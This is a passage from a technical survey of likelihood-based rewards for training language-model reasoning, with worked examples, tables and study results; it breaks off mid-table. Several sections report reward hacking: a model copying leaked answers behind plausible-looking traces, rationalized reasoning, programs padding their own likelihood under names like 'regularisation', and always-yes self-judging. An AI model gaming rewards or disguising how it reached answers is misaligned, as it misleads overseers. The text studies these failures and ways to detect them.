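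| Announcement | "This is a simple price problem. The total is 8." | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Rationalization | "12 pens are four packs of three, and 4 × 2 = 8." | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Empty trace | (nothing) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The rationalization and the derivation have the same words, so nobody could tell them apart by reading them. The difference is that the model that wrote the rationalization had already reached the answer before it wrote anything.

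Every reward covered so far scores the derivation above the empty trace, but none scores it above the announcement. Subtracting the score of an empty trace, as RLPR and Native Reasoning Training (NRT) do, shows that the rationalization adds only 0.01. But if a model has already settled a question, all its traces score about the same, whatever their length, even if empty. The reward then gives the model no incentive to keep reasoning, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn tiny differences between traces into large updates.

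Announcements are less of a threat than the table suggests, because the model writes its trace without seeing the gold answer. Suppose the gold answer is "8" and the model announces a guess, which is "8" 30% of the time. The probability of "8" is then 0.97 after a right guess and 0.01 after a wrong one, so the average probability reward is 0.30, the same as for an empty trace. A lucky guess still gets as much credit as a sound derivation.

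The log-probability reward discourages guessing, averaging −3.23 for announced guesses and −1.20 for an empty trace. By the same arithmetic, a derivation that sometimes goes wrong must reach "8" at least 30% of the time to beat an empty trace under the probability reward, but at least 74% of the time under the log-probability reward. A model that becomes too certain after reasoning can therefore score better by not reasoning, even when reasoning would more than double its success rate.

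### Traces that disappear on long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that training can remove the reasoning. They used the same two 3-billion-parameter models as in their short-answer experiments and trained them on two datasets of about 50,000 examples each: NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, which contains general instructions with mostly long answers. No program can check such answers, so they measured how well the trained models predicted held-out gold answers. Each cell below gives the average trace length in tokens, then the perplexity of the gold answer.

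| Training | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474 / 3.62 | 226 / 3.27 | 134 / 3.85 | 84 / 4.04 |
| Supervised, no trace | 5 / 3.04 | 5 / 2.77 | 5 / 2.56 | 5 / 2.44 |
| Log-probability | 9 / 3.04 | 5 / 2.77 | 14 / 2.56 | 17 / 2.44 |
| Token average | 9 / 3.05 | 10 / 2.78 | 9 / 2.59 | 15 / 2.46 |
| JEPO | 34 / 3.04 | 14 / 2.78 | 15 / 2.57 | 17 / 2.45 |
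| Probability | 470 / 3.62 | 225 / 3.27 | 59 / 4.84 | 17 / 3.66 |

With the log-probability reward, traces shrank to between 5 and 17 tokens, and perplexity only matched that of supervised training. These lengths include formatting tokens, so a 5-token trace is empty. The few remaining words made almost no difference. On NuminaProof, averaging the gold answer's probability over 32 traces gave the same log-probability as using one trace, to four decimal places. With the probability reward, traces stayed long on the proofs, but only because the reward was too small for the model to learn anything.

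Short mathematical answers gave a different result. Traces shortened early in log-probability training but then recovered, and they ended at 299 to 533 tokens.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation for the collapse, but they found a likely cause of the initial shortening. Before training, they sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems from a dataset. Among traces for the same problem, longer ones tended to give the gold answer a lower log-probability, on both NuminaProof and MATH. On MATH, the average correlation between trace length and the gold answer's probability was slightly positive. Training compares traces for the same problem, so only the log-probability reward pushed the model toward shorter ones. The pens example shows one way this could happen, since a trace has to be much more reliable to beat an empty one under that reward.

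It is less clear why the traces never recover on long answers. One suggestion is that long traces are harder to learn from, because the reward doesn't show which of several hundred tokens helped. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this wouldn't explain why the probability reward caused no early shortening on short answers. They add that if this explanation were right, penalizing short traces should have worked. They also suggest that a long answer gives the model time to reason internally while it processes the answer's tokens.

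When a model scores a gold proof, it reads each correct step before predicting the next one. The proof itself may therefore supply most of the reasoning, leaving a trace little to add after the first few lines. A trace could then help the model write a new proof even if it is useless for predicting an existing one.

### Attempts to keep the reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried two ways to keep the traces long. In one, they strengthened the penalty for moving away from the original model. Separately, they added a penalty for every token by which a trace fell short of a threshold, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens. They set the length penalty to roughly cancel what the model had gained by shortening its traces in the first 40 steps. Both methods kept the traces longer but made the gold answers less likely.

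The original Llama model predicted the gold proof better straight after the question than after its own trace. The researchers therefore also tried first training it to predict gold proofs after sampled traces, without training it to produce the traces. In the reinforcement learning that followed, traces settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched that of supervised training with the same amount of computation.

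Tang and colleagues got a better result with JEPO on a similar set of proofs. Their Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters predicted held-out proofs better than supervised models, both after the same number of passes over the data and at the end of training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this training lasted about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Reasoning may therefore help with long answers, but only after much more training.

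JEPO's advantage may not have come from useful reasoning in its traces. When Tang and colleagues removed the answer term, which trains the model directly on the gold proofs, the 70-billion-parameter model's progress leveled off at a worse value, so JEPO relied heavily on that term. They note that placing changing traces before the answer makes this training more varied, which might reduce overfitting even if the traces were useless. Repeating the supervised training with traces from unrelated problems would help show whether the advantage came from this variety or from the reasoning.

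Both studies measured only how well models predict existing proofs, not the quality of the proofs they write. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of traces on writing more directly in *OPERA*. They replaced Qwen3-8B's traces with those of stronger models and had Qwen3-8B write the final text. Its score on a creative-writing benchmark was 25.7 with its own traces, 26.3 with DeepSeek's, 27.6 with Qwen3-32B's and 31.8 with LongCat's. Traces can therefore affect long answers, although two of the three gains are small. Qwen3-8B may also have simply reused ideas or draft passages from the stronger models' traces, which would be the long-answer equivalent of an announcement.

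Jiang and colleagues then rewarded a model for steps that contain a word such as "wait" or "but" and raise the log-probability of a reference text. They counted these steps instead of adding up the increases, and each further step earned less. Without this part of the reward, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 49.8 to 41.6 on one of the four writing tests, but by at most 1.6 points on the other three. This reward doesn't distinguish reasoning from announcement either, since a model could reveal its intended text a little at a time and start each part with "wait".

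### Easy tokens and trivial traces

Wang and colleagues attribute a similar collapse to the token-average reward, which gives easy tokens so much weight that an empty trace can score best. Suppose that with an empty trace, an answer has 98 easy tokens with a probability of 0.95 each and two hard ones with a probability of 0.2 each. A trace that raises the hard tokens to 0.6 but lowers the easy ones to 0.94 reduces the average from 0.935 to 0.933. The reward therefore favors the empty trace, even though the reasoning tripled the probability of both hard tokens.

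To test this, they trained Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on 200,000 general question-answer pairs with no worked reasoning. During training, they tracked the length and entropy of the traces and had another language model rate their quality. With their reimplementation of RLPR, which uses the token average, all three measures fell quickly for both models, and the traces became short and repetitive. With the geometric mean and the weighted sums, the traces stayed long and varied, and their quality held steady or improved.

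The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks and the score on one of them, GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Training | Llama 3B, average | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, average | Llama 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 36.4 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Token average | 35.7 | 33.0 | 50.8 | 65.0 |
| Geometric mean | 37.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 | 70.3 |
| Weighted sum, $1/c_{\text{base}}$ | 38.0 | 44.3 | 53.3 | 66.3 |
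| Weighted sum, $-\log c_{\text{base}}$ | 39.9 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 76.0 |

The rewards that preserved reasoning led to higher average scores. But the larger model trained on the token average scored 65.0 on GSM8K, more than twice the supervised model's score, despite its poor reasoning traces. Either it reasoned better on arithmetic than on the training questions, or much of the gain didn't depend on good written reasoning.

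Wang and colleagues also checked whether training made the hard tokens more likely. Compared with supervised training, the $1/c_{\text{base}}$ weighting raised the probability of the most uncertain tokens by up to 15%. The geometric mean barely raised it, yet the 8-billion-parameter model had a higher benchmark average with the geometric mean than with that weighting. Better prediction of hard tokens therefore can't explain all of the benchmark gains.

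Easy tokens can't fully explain the collapse either. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, traces shrank just as much with the log-probability reward, which easy tokens dominate less. They also tried the log-probability per token, which ranks traces in the same order as the geometric mean, and traces fell to between 9 and 14 tokens. The outcomes may differ because NRT gives zero reward to every trace that scores below an empty one, so if all the traces for a question do harm, shortening them doesn't increase the reward. But the two studies also used different data and starting models, so this comparison can't identify the cause.

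### Answer tokens that depend on the trace

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, look for the parts of an answer that reasoning affects. Their method, DRO, samples several traces for a question and measures how much the probability of each gold token varies between them. Tokens that vary more get more weight:

$$r_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\;\mathrm{clip}\big(c_{i,j},\, \lambda_{\text{low}},\, \lambda_{\text{high}}\big)$$

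Here $c_{i,j}$ is the probability of gold token $j$ after trace $i$, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that probability across traces, and $\omega$ controls how strongly the reward favors tokens that vary. Suppose 3 tokens in a 100-token answer have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the others have 0.01. With $\omega = 10$, those 3 tokens get 36% of the total weight, compared with 3% in a plain average. Clipping removes small changes in the probabilities of tokens that are almost certain (such as above 0.85) or very unlikely (such as below 0.05).

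Xu and colleagues estimate that only about 2–3% of the tokens in their long reference answers depend on the reasoning, and often less than 1% in a set of legal contracts. As the answer's length $T$ grows, the influence of these few tokens on a plain average falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ if the other tokens vary independently, or $1/T$ if they vary together.

In one example from the DRO paper, the task is to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. In one trace, the model correctly worked out that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph, while in another it gave up. A plain sum of log-probabilities ranked the failed attempt higher because the better trace had made the section number "2" less likely. DRO reversed the ranking by giving more weight to the tokens "gives", "existing" and a period.

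Variation across traces shows only that a token depends on what the trace contains, not that the dependence comes from reasoning. In the pens problem, the probability of "8" would vary greatly between traces that announced different guesses, so DRO would give that token a large weight. A trace could also change the probability of "gives" or "existing" by using similar phrasing.

Xu and colleagues found that a token-level reward can also fail when none of the responses in a group meaningfully revises the paragraph. The responses still got different scores, and training on those differences eventually caused the model to collapse. DRO therefore has the model write yes-or-no criteria for each task and discards a group if too few of its responses meet them. It also skips questions on which the answer's probability hardly varies. Xu and colleagues report that the full method beat their baselines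 on four datasets covering scientific writing, medicine, legal contracts and finance, and reached comparable performance up to two to three times faster. Since the method combines a new reward with these filters, its success doesn't show how much the token weights contribute.

In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues instead reward individual steps. They argue that scoring only the final answer can lead models to take shortcuts based on flawed logic. Their method measures how much a model's partial trace raises the log-probability of the rest of a reference trace. The baseline is that log-probability with the partial trace masked, which removes credit for text that was easy to predict anyway.

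The quality of this reward depends on the reference trace. The model writes several candidate traces after seeing the gold answer, and the method keeps the one that makes that answer most probable. That could easily be a trace that only states the answer. The step reward, which is meant to supervise reasoning, might then train the model to imitate traces that state the answer without reasoning.

### Cutting a trace short

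Shortening a trace can reveal whether the model had already settled on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use this idea to define the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). For each length $k$, they keep the first $k$ tokens of a trace and measure the probability $p_k$ that the model then gives its own final answer. They compare it with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens:

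$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. In the pens example, suppose the probability of "8" stays at 0.30 for the first 80% of the derivation and then jumps to 0.97. With natural logarithms, CIR is 0.23. For the rationalization, during which the answer's probability barely moves, CIR is below 0.001.

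*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test, called TRACE, to detect models that exploit leaked answers. In one experiment, the researchers put the correct answer in front of each mathematics problem, disguised as a problem number. Qwen2.5-3B learned to copy it while still writing traces that looked like normal working, sometimes introducing an error to arrive at the leaked number. When the researchers cut such a trace short and forced an answer, the model often gave the leaked number, even when the cut came long before the written reasoning reached it.

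TRACE plots the expected reward against the share of the trace the model has written and uses the area under the curve as a score. A high score means that the model could have earned the reward early in the trace. In one comparison, TRACE reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces leveled off near 0.7. But a model can also score high without any leak if the question is easy enough to answer from the start. Wang, Joshi and colleagues therefore flag only scores above the model's average score before training.

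### Deleting the answer

Deleting the answer from a trace can help distinguish a trace that derives the answer from one that only announces it. Cutting the trace short doesn't, because the probability of the answer jumps near the end in both cases. The concern that explanations give away the answer is older than these rewards. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Hase, Zhang and colleagues, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, on whether models can give non-trivial explanations of their behavior.

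Their own deletion test measures the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). They remove every exact match of the model's answer from the trace and give the rest to a strong verifier model. The verifier answers once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if its two answers agree and 0 if they don't, so a high average SR means the question adds little to what the trace already contains.

With the answer removed, the pens derivation still contains "4 × 2 =", so the verifier can recover 8 without the question. The announcement contains only "This is a simple price problem. The total is", so the verifier needs the question. Together, the two measures can separate all four kinds of trace:

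| Kind of trace | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | High | 1 |
| Announcement | High | 0 |
| Rationalization | Near 0 | 1 |
| Empty trace | 0 | 0 |

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues acknowledge that SR is easy to satisfy. A trace can pass without containing every necessary step, and a model could pass by copying the question into its trace. The researchers therefore built a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question. Exact matching can miss an answer written in different words, such as "eight".

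A gold-answer reward could include a similar test with only one extra pass of the network per trace. One could compute the gold answer's probability after the full trace and again after a copy with the answer removed, then give credit only for the probability that remains. But removing the answer can also damage a sound derivation if the same number appears in an earlier step, and the result would depend on how well the model handles text with gaps.

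### Accuracy without useful reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues rewarded only the final answer when they trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems that programs can score. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, so on those tasks the model's answer was usually fixed before it wrote its reasoning.

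On a task that involves applying a series of operations to a matrix, the model got more answers right even as its traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate results. Across all tasks, accuracy gains correlated with changes in SR (0.57) but not significantly with changes in CIR (0.17). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

To check whether the reasoning was necessary, they trained the model again with the same setup but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On tasks where at least one measure ended higher, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. Low scores on both measures therefore seem to identify tasks where the written reasoning contributes little.

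One remedy was to train the model on examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks where both measures were near zero, o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, wrote traces that explained the steps. The model was trained on these traces but not on the final answers.

| Example traces | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
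| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy rose as well, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with larger sets. This suggests the model lacked a workable method for these tasks until the examples taught it one, which it could then improve by reinforcement learning.

The other remedy used no example traces and added either CIR or SR to the reward for correct answers. Improving one generally improved the other. The gains remained under the stricter version of SR, so the model wasn't just copying the question. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward, though more informative traces would make the model's work easier to check.

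These experiments rewarded correct answers rather than the probability of a gold answer. Under exact matching, the two rewards have the same average for any given trace. The probability reward therefore gives the model no extra incentive to write reasoning that it needs or that a reader can follow, so training on it could produce similar failures.

CIR and SR would not necessarily fall on the same number of tasks. ReasoningGym's programs can accept several correct answers or give partial credit, which breaks the equivalence. The probability reward also provides a signal when every sampled answer is wrong, so training may proceed differently. The result applies even less directly to the log-probability and token-average rewards, which have different objectives.

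Traces do seem to matter for short mathematical answers, since Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models solved far more problems with them than after supervised training without them. But the training methods also differed, so some of that gap may come from reinforcement learning itself. Training the model to answer immediately with the same reward, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did, would show how much of the gap comes from the written reasoning.

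## When the model being trained also does the scoring

VeriFree and JEPO use the policy itself as the scorer. Each update therefore changes both the reasoning traces and the probabilities used to score them. The reward may rise because the model is writing better traces, or because it has learned to assign high probability to the gold answer regardless of the trace.

### Better traces or learned answers

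Suppose the gold answer is "8", and the model writes a sound trace half the time and a flawed one half the time. The probability of "8" is 0.8 after the sound trace and 0.1 after the flawed one, so the average probability reward is 0.45. The average rises to 0.625 if the trace term leads the model to write the sound trace 75% of the time. It rises by the same amount if the answer term instead raises the probability of "8" after the flawed trace from 0.1 to 0.45. Only in the first case has the model learned something about reasoning that might help with other questions.

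The log-probability reward trains the model to give the gold answer even after a trace that contradicts it, as in the earlier apples example. For a one-token answer with probability $c$, this reward pushes up the answer's logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) in proportion to $1-c$, while the probability reward pushes it up in proportion to $c(1-c)$. In that example, $c$ is 0.1 after the flawed trace and 0.8 after the sound one. The log-probability reward therefore pushes harder after the flawed trace (0.9 versus 0.2), whereas the probability reward does so after the sound one (0.16 versus 0.09).

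The clearest case of a reward rising through the answer term comes from Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who found that reasoning traces collapsed when the answers were long. Held-out gold answers still became more likely, so the models had learned something general about what such answers contain without learning to reason in writing.

### Frozen and moving scorers

Freezing the scorer removes the answer term, so only changes in the text before the answer can raise the reward. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested whether this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, for example when a financial table covers two years and the user hasn't said which one. Another model, GPT-4o, played the user. Part of the reward was the increase in the gold answer's log-probability due to the user's reply:

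$$\log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it})$$

A frozen copy of the model computed these probabilities in one run, and the current policy computed them in another. A third run left out this part of the reward. F1 here measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the gold answer.

| Scorer | F1, all questions | F1 after asking | Share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked |
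|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% |
| Current policy | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23% |
| No likelihood reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% |

Using the current policy as scorer gave worse results than using no likelihood reward. The reward didn't become inflated, since its average during training rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, compared with a rise from 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen copy. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to a reward that keeps shifting as the policy changes. Another possibility is that the policy became better at guessing the answer without the user's reply, which would leave less room for the reply to raise the answer's probability. A reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a reward of 1.39, but one that raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 gives only 0.25. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

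A frozen scorer becomes outdated as training changes how the policy writes, because it has to score traces unlike any it would produce. As a compromise, *NOVER* replaces the scorer's weights every 100 steps with a mixture of 90% old scorer and 10% current policy. The starting weights still make up 35% of the scorer after 1,000 steps, but only 0.5% after 5,000.

Without updates to the scorer, some runs produced overlong, garbled traces, and others produced almost no reasoning, such as a single keyword naming the problem's subject. Updating the scorer greatly reduced both failures, though traces still occasionally became overlong. Stable training also required the efficiency reward and a rule that gave malformed outputs zero reward.

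This evidence is weaker than that from the clarification experiment because it measures the length of the model's outputs, not their accuracy. The score's built-in bias toward longer traces may also have caused some of the overlong ones.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, also found a problem with a fixed scorer, but their reward doesn't use a gold answer. It measures how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform, averaged over its response. With a fixed scorer, the policy learned after about 100 steps to raise this average by appending a problem it had already solved to its response. This didn't happen when the evolving policy was the scorer.

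This exploit doesn't carry over directly to gold-answer rewards, because adding an easy problem to the trace doesn't change which answer gets scored. None of these three studies compares a frozen scorer, a slowly updated one and the policy itself on the same task, so they don't show which scorer is best for training reasoning traces.

### Memorized answers

When training repeats questions, the answer term can make the model memorize each gold answer. In the simplest case, a question has two possible one-token answers, and each visit to it takes one gradient step on the answer term with a fixed step size. Raising the gold answer's probability from 5% to 50% then takes about 6 times as many visits with the probability reward as with the log-probability reward. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 130 times as many. The probability reward therefore protects much better than the log-probability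 reward against memorizing answers that start with a low probability.

With a frozen scorer, the policy can still memorize answers, but only by learning to write them in its trace. If a lucky guess earns a high reward on one pass, the policy can learn to repeat that answer in its trace on the next, which can also happen with a binary reward.

The risk of memorizing answers depends on how often training repeats each question. Zhou and colleagues trained their smaller models on 16 questions per step for about 4,000 steps. That is 64,000 questions in total, or roughly one pass over their set of 61,000. Their largest model didn't complete a full pass. The models trained with VeriFree therefore had little chance to memorize answers through repetition, although each time a question came up, they trained on its gold answer after eight different traces.

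*NOVER* uses only 2,000 training questions for several of its datasets and trains for up to 5,000 steps. A 5,000-step run makes at least 2.5 passes over 2,000 questions. The paper also reports stable training for more than 200,000 steps, or at least 100 passes over a dataset of that size. Stable means that the traces kept a reasonable length and stayed varied, but a model that had memorized the answers might also produce such traces.

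Tests on new questions can show whether a model has learned more than the training answers. When Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from their training data, VeriFree still improved scores on mathematics benchmarks. Memorizing the training answers can't explain this improvement, but reinforcing Qwen's existing habits might.

A more direct check would be to measure, at intervals during training, the probability the model gives each training question's gold answer after an empty trace. If that probability rose as fast as the reward, the traces would no longer be contributing much.

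### Why a fixed answer limits inflation

The probabilities of all possible complete answers after a given trace must sum to one:

$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) + \sum_{y \neq y^*} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) = 1$$

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so the model can raise its score only by shifting probability to the gold answer from other answers. Raising the gold answer's probability from 0.3 to 0.8 takes 0.5 away from the rest. The probability reward can never exceed 1, and the log-probability reward can never exceed 0.

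The lost probability may still come from another correct wording, such as "1.6" for "8/5". The limit also applies to each question separately, so it doesn't stop the model from memorizing the gold answer to every training question.

The token-average reward is less constrained, because only the probabilities at each position have to sum to one. Suppose a model begins its answer with "New" 60% of the time, then continues with "York" or "Orleans" equally often. The token average is 0.55 for both "New York" and "New Orleans". If the model always begins with "New", both averages rise to 0.75. The rewards for the gold answer and a wrong answer can therefore rise together if the answers share tokens.

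### Programs that report their own likelihood

The score can be inflated much more when the model writes the program that computes it. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write probabilistic programs, which describe how data might have arisen and calculate how likely the observed data are. The reward was the log-likelihood that the program calculated for data consisting of three yes-or-no outcomes.

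Three coin flips have eight possible sequences, and a valid program's probabilities for them sum to one. The table shows what four invented programs would earn if all three flips came up heads.

| Program | Value for three heads | Sum over all eight sequences | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.125 | 1 | −2.08 |
| Coin with 90% heads | 0.729 | 1 | −0.32 |
| Fair coin, every value doubled | 0.25 | 2 | −1.39 |
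| Fair coin, 5 added to every log-likelihood | 18.6 | 148 | 2.92 |

The biased coin gets a higher reward, but it would score badly if the flips came up tails. The last two programs raise the value of every sequence without predicting any better. Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking and define it as writing a program whose values don't sum (or, for continuous data, integrate) to one.

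In two training runs of just under 30 steps each, checks found such programs by step 5. A valid program can't earn more than 0 on these data, but some programs reached the researchers' reward cap of 20. Every program that earned more than 3 added an arbitrary term to its own score, sometimes under an innocent name such as "regularisation". The exploits had not become dominant by the end of training, and only 106 of about 34,600 working programs earned a positive reward. The prompt had also listed the construct that adds arbitrary terms as one the model could use.

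The researchers then designed a restricted language with three rules:

- A program must use each data point exactly once, by scoring it under a probability distribution. It can reuse the value afterwards.
- It can't add arbitrary terms to its score.
- It can't add two probability densities together, since the result would sum to two.

The values of every program in this language provably sum to one. Each data point contributes a factor that is a proper probability distribution given the earlier data points, so the product is also a proper distribution. The logarithmic score therefore serves its purpose again, since it rewards accurate forecasts only if their probabilities sum to one.

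A checker based on these rules rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted a legitimate program. The exploits came from the highest-scoring programs, so the test is weaker evidence about subtler ones. The rules also exclude some legitimate models. Of 1,163 models written in Stan, a widely used statistical language, 62% fit a similar set of rules with little or no change.

Likelihood hacking doesn't apply to a reward based on the probability of a complete gold answer. The network's final operation, softmax, forces the probabilities of all possible next tokens to sum to one, and the policy can't add terms to the calculation.

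### Responses scored by their own likelihood

Even a properly normalized, frozen scorer can produce inflated scores if the model being trained chooses which text is scored. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests with extra constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. A program can check the constraint but not whether the response answers the request. Training on that check alone made Qwen3-1.7B satisfy more constraints but give worse answers.

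The researchers tried to preserve quality by adding a bonus for responses to which the original model assigned high probability given the request alone. A response that satisfied at least one constraint received a bonus of 0.1 times the exponential of its average log-likelihood per token. GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
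|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint check only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Check plus likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Check plus bonus within limits (CALIF) | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the bonus, average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Quality fell almost as far without the bonus, so the bonus can't explain the whole decline. The bonus led to long, repetitive responses instead of short, uninformative ones. With it, the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 before training to 0.177 after.

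Repetition raises a response's average log-likelihood because the model gives text a high probability once it has appeared in the context. If each token of a sentence has a probability of 0.2, the average log-likelihood is −1.61. If the model then repeats the sentence four times, with each repeated token at 0.95, the average rises to −0.36. The probabilities of all possible responses still sum to one, but the policy can produce a response with a higher average per token.

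The CALIF method sets limits on likelihood for each prompt. It has the original model write one response with the constraints and one without them, then measures how likely each is given the request alone. A response gets a bonus if its likelihood falls between these two values, and no reward if its likelihood is higher than the unconstrained response's. Without this upper limit, quality fell to 3.51.

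Repeating a phrase in a reasoning trace wouldn't inflate a gold-answer reward in this way, because the score doesn't include the trace's own likelihood. The problem could return if the model writes the reference text, as in the step-reward method of Zhong and colleagues. There, the likelihood of the model-written reference trace later serves as the reward, so a predictable reference could make high scores easier to get.

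### A generator that checks its own work

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that judges its own responses. Each prompt comes with a checklist of requirements. The model writes a response, then checks whether the response meets each requirement, answering yes or no. The reward is the share of yes answers.

As with a self-scored gold answer, the model can raise this reward by writing better responses or by becoming more willing to answer yes. Dash and colleagues call the second outcome always-yes collapse and give two reasons for it. The model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of responses it writes most easily. Also, because writing and judging use the same weights, an update that makes the judge more lenient raises the reward just as well as one that improves the response.

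Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, initially scored 73.9 on IFEval, a test of instruction following that programs can grade. After 400 steps of training on its own verdicts, its score had fallen to 55.1. In a separate experiment, a frozen copy of the original model did the judging, and the score was 73.8 after 200 steps. Freezing the judge therefore avoided the collapse over that period, but the original model was too weak a judge to produce any improvement. With a stronger external model as the judge, the score rose to 84.0 in the same number of steps.

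Soft-SVeRL, the stabilized version, keeps the shared weights but also trains the model to judge labeled examples and examples from its own recent responses. It takes several verdicts on each requirement and penalizes yes verdicts on responses that failed the checklist overall. This raised the IFEval score to 77.0, but that score was measured after only 100 steps, so it isn't clear whether the method would remain stable for as long as the unprotected run lasted.

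Always-yes collapse applies only partly to gold-answer rewards. A model that judges its own outputs can raise its reward on every prompt, including new ones, by learning to always say "yes". To give the gold answer after any trace, a model usually has to learn a different answer for each question. Datasets with few possible answers are an exception. If 70% of the gold answers are "yes", a model can earn an average probability reward of 0.7 by always answering "yes".

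## Searching for prompts that make the right answer likely

Prompt search changes only the text a model reads along with a question. The weights stay frozen, so the scorer can't drift as it does when a policy scores itself, and any rise in the likelihood of the gold answers must come from the prompt. For a prompt $\rho$ and $K$ example questions with gold answers, the score is

$$S(\rho) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log P(y_i^* \mid \rho, x_i)$$

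A search computes this score for several candidate prompts on the same examples, keeps the best ones, and revises them to produce new candidates. When the budget runs out, the best-scoring prompt is used for new questions.

Xia, Tang and Deng (2026), in *EMO*, point out that supervised fine-tuning and prompt search can both maximize a model's confidence in the right answer, fine-tuning by changing only the weights and prompt search by changing only the prompt. A short prompt can store far fewer answers than billions of weights can, but it can still overfit, because prompt searches often use only a few dozen examples or fewer.

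### From trigger words to written instructions

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) is an early attempt to find prompts that maximize the probability of true facts. Searching with gradients was unstable and often produced unnatural English. Refining existing prompts worked better if one could pick the best prompt for each fact afterwards, but combinations of the refined prompts did slightly worse than combinations of the originals, possibly because some had overfitted.

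AutoPrompt (2020) used gradients to estimate how much replacing a word in the prompt would change the probability of the right answer, and greedily made the most promising replacements. From 2021, other methods learned continuous prompts, which are vectors placed directly in the model's input instead of words. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust these vectors, but they usually don't correspond to any readable text.

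CoOp ("context optimization") applied learned vectors to image classifiers that compare a picture with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". It replaces the words around the class name with vectors trained to maximize the log-probability of the correct class on a few labeled images. Researchers later found that this training made the classifier overconfident about classes missing from those images. The training pushes the text representations of the classes apart, which widens the gaps between their scores even for classes the classifier hasn't learned to distinguish.

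Later methods went back to searching for prompts made of words. RLPrompt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose the prompt's tokens. Many of its prompts were gibberish but still improved accuracy, sometimes on models other than the one used in the search. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE, 2023) instead gives a language model some inputs and outputs, has it propose instructions that would explain them, and keeps the proposals that score best.

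*GFLOWPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several of these methods on six text classification tasks, with 16 training examples per class. Continuous prompts averaged 61.1% and RLPrompt 61.3%, both below the 65.2% of hand-written prompts, while APE reached 70.1%. Continuous prompts scored highest of any method on one task (89.0%) but did about as well as guessing on another (34.9%, with three possible answers). With so few examples, searching among readable instructions seems safer than optimizing vectors or arbitrary tokens.

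### A more likely prompt can be less accurate

Suppose a search compares two prompts on ten yes/no questions, and the model answers with whichever of the two words is more probable.

| Prompt | Probability of the gold answers | Correct answers | Total log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 on all ten | 10 | −5.98 |
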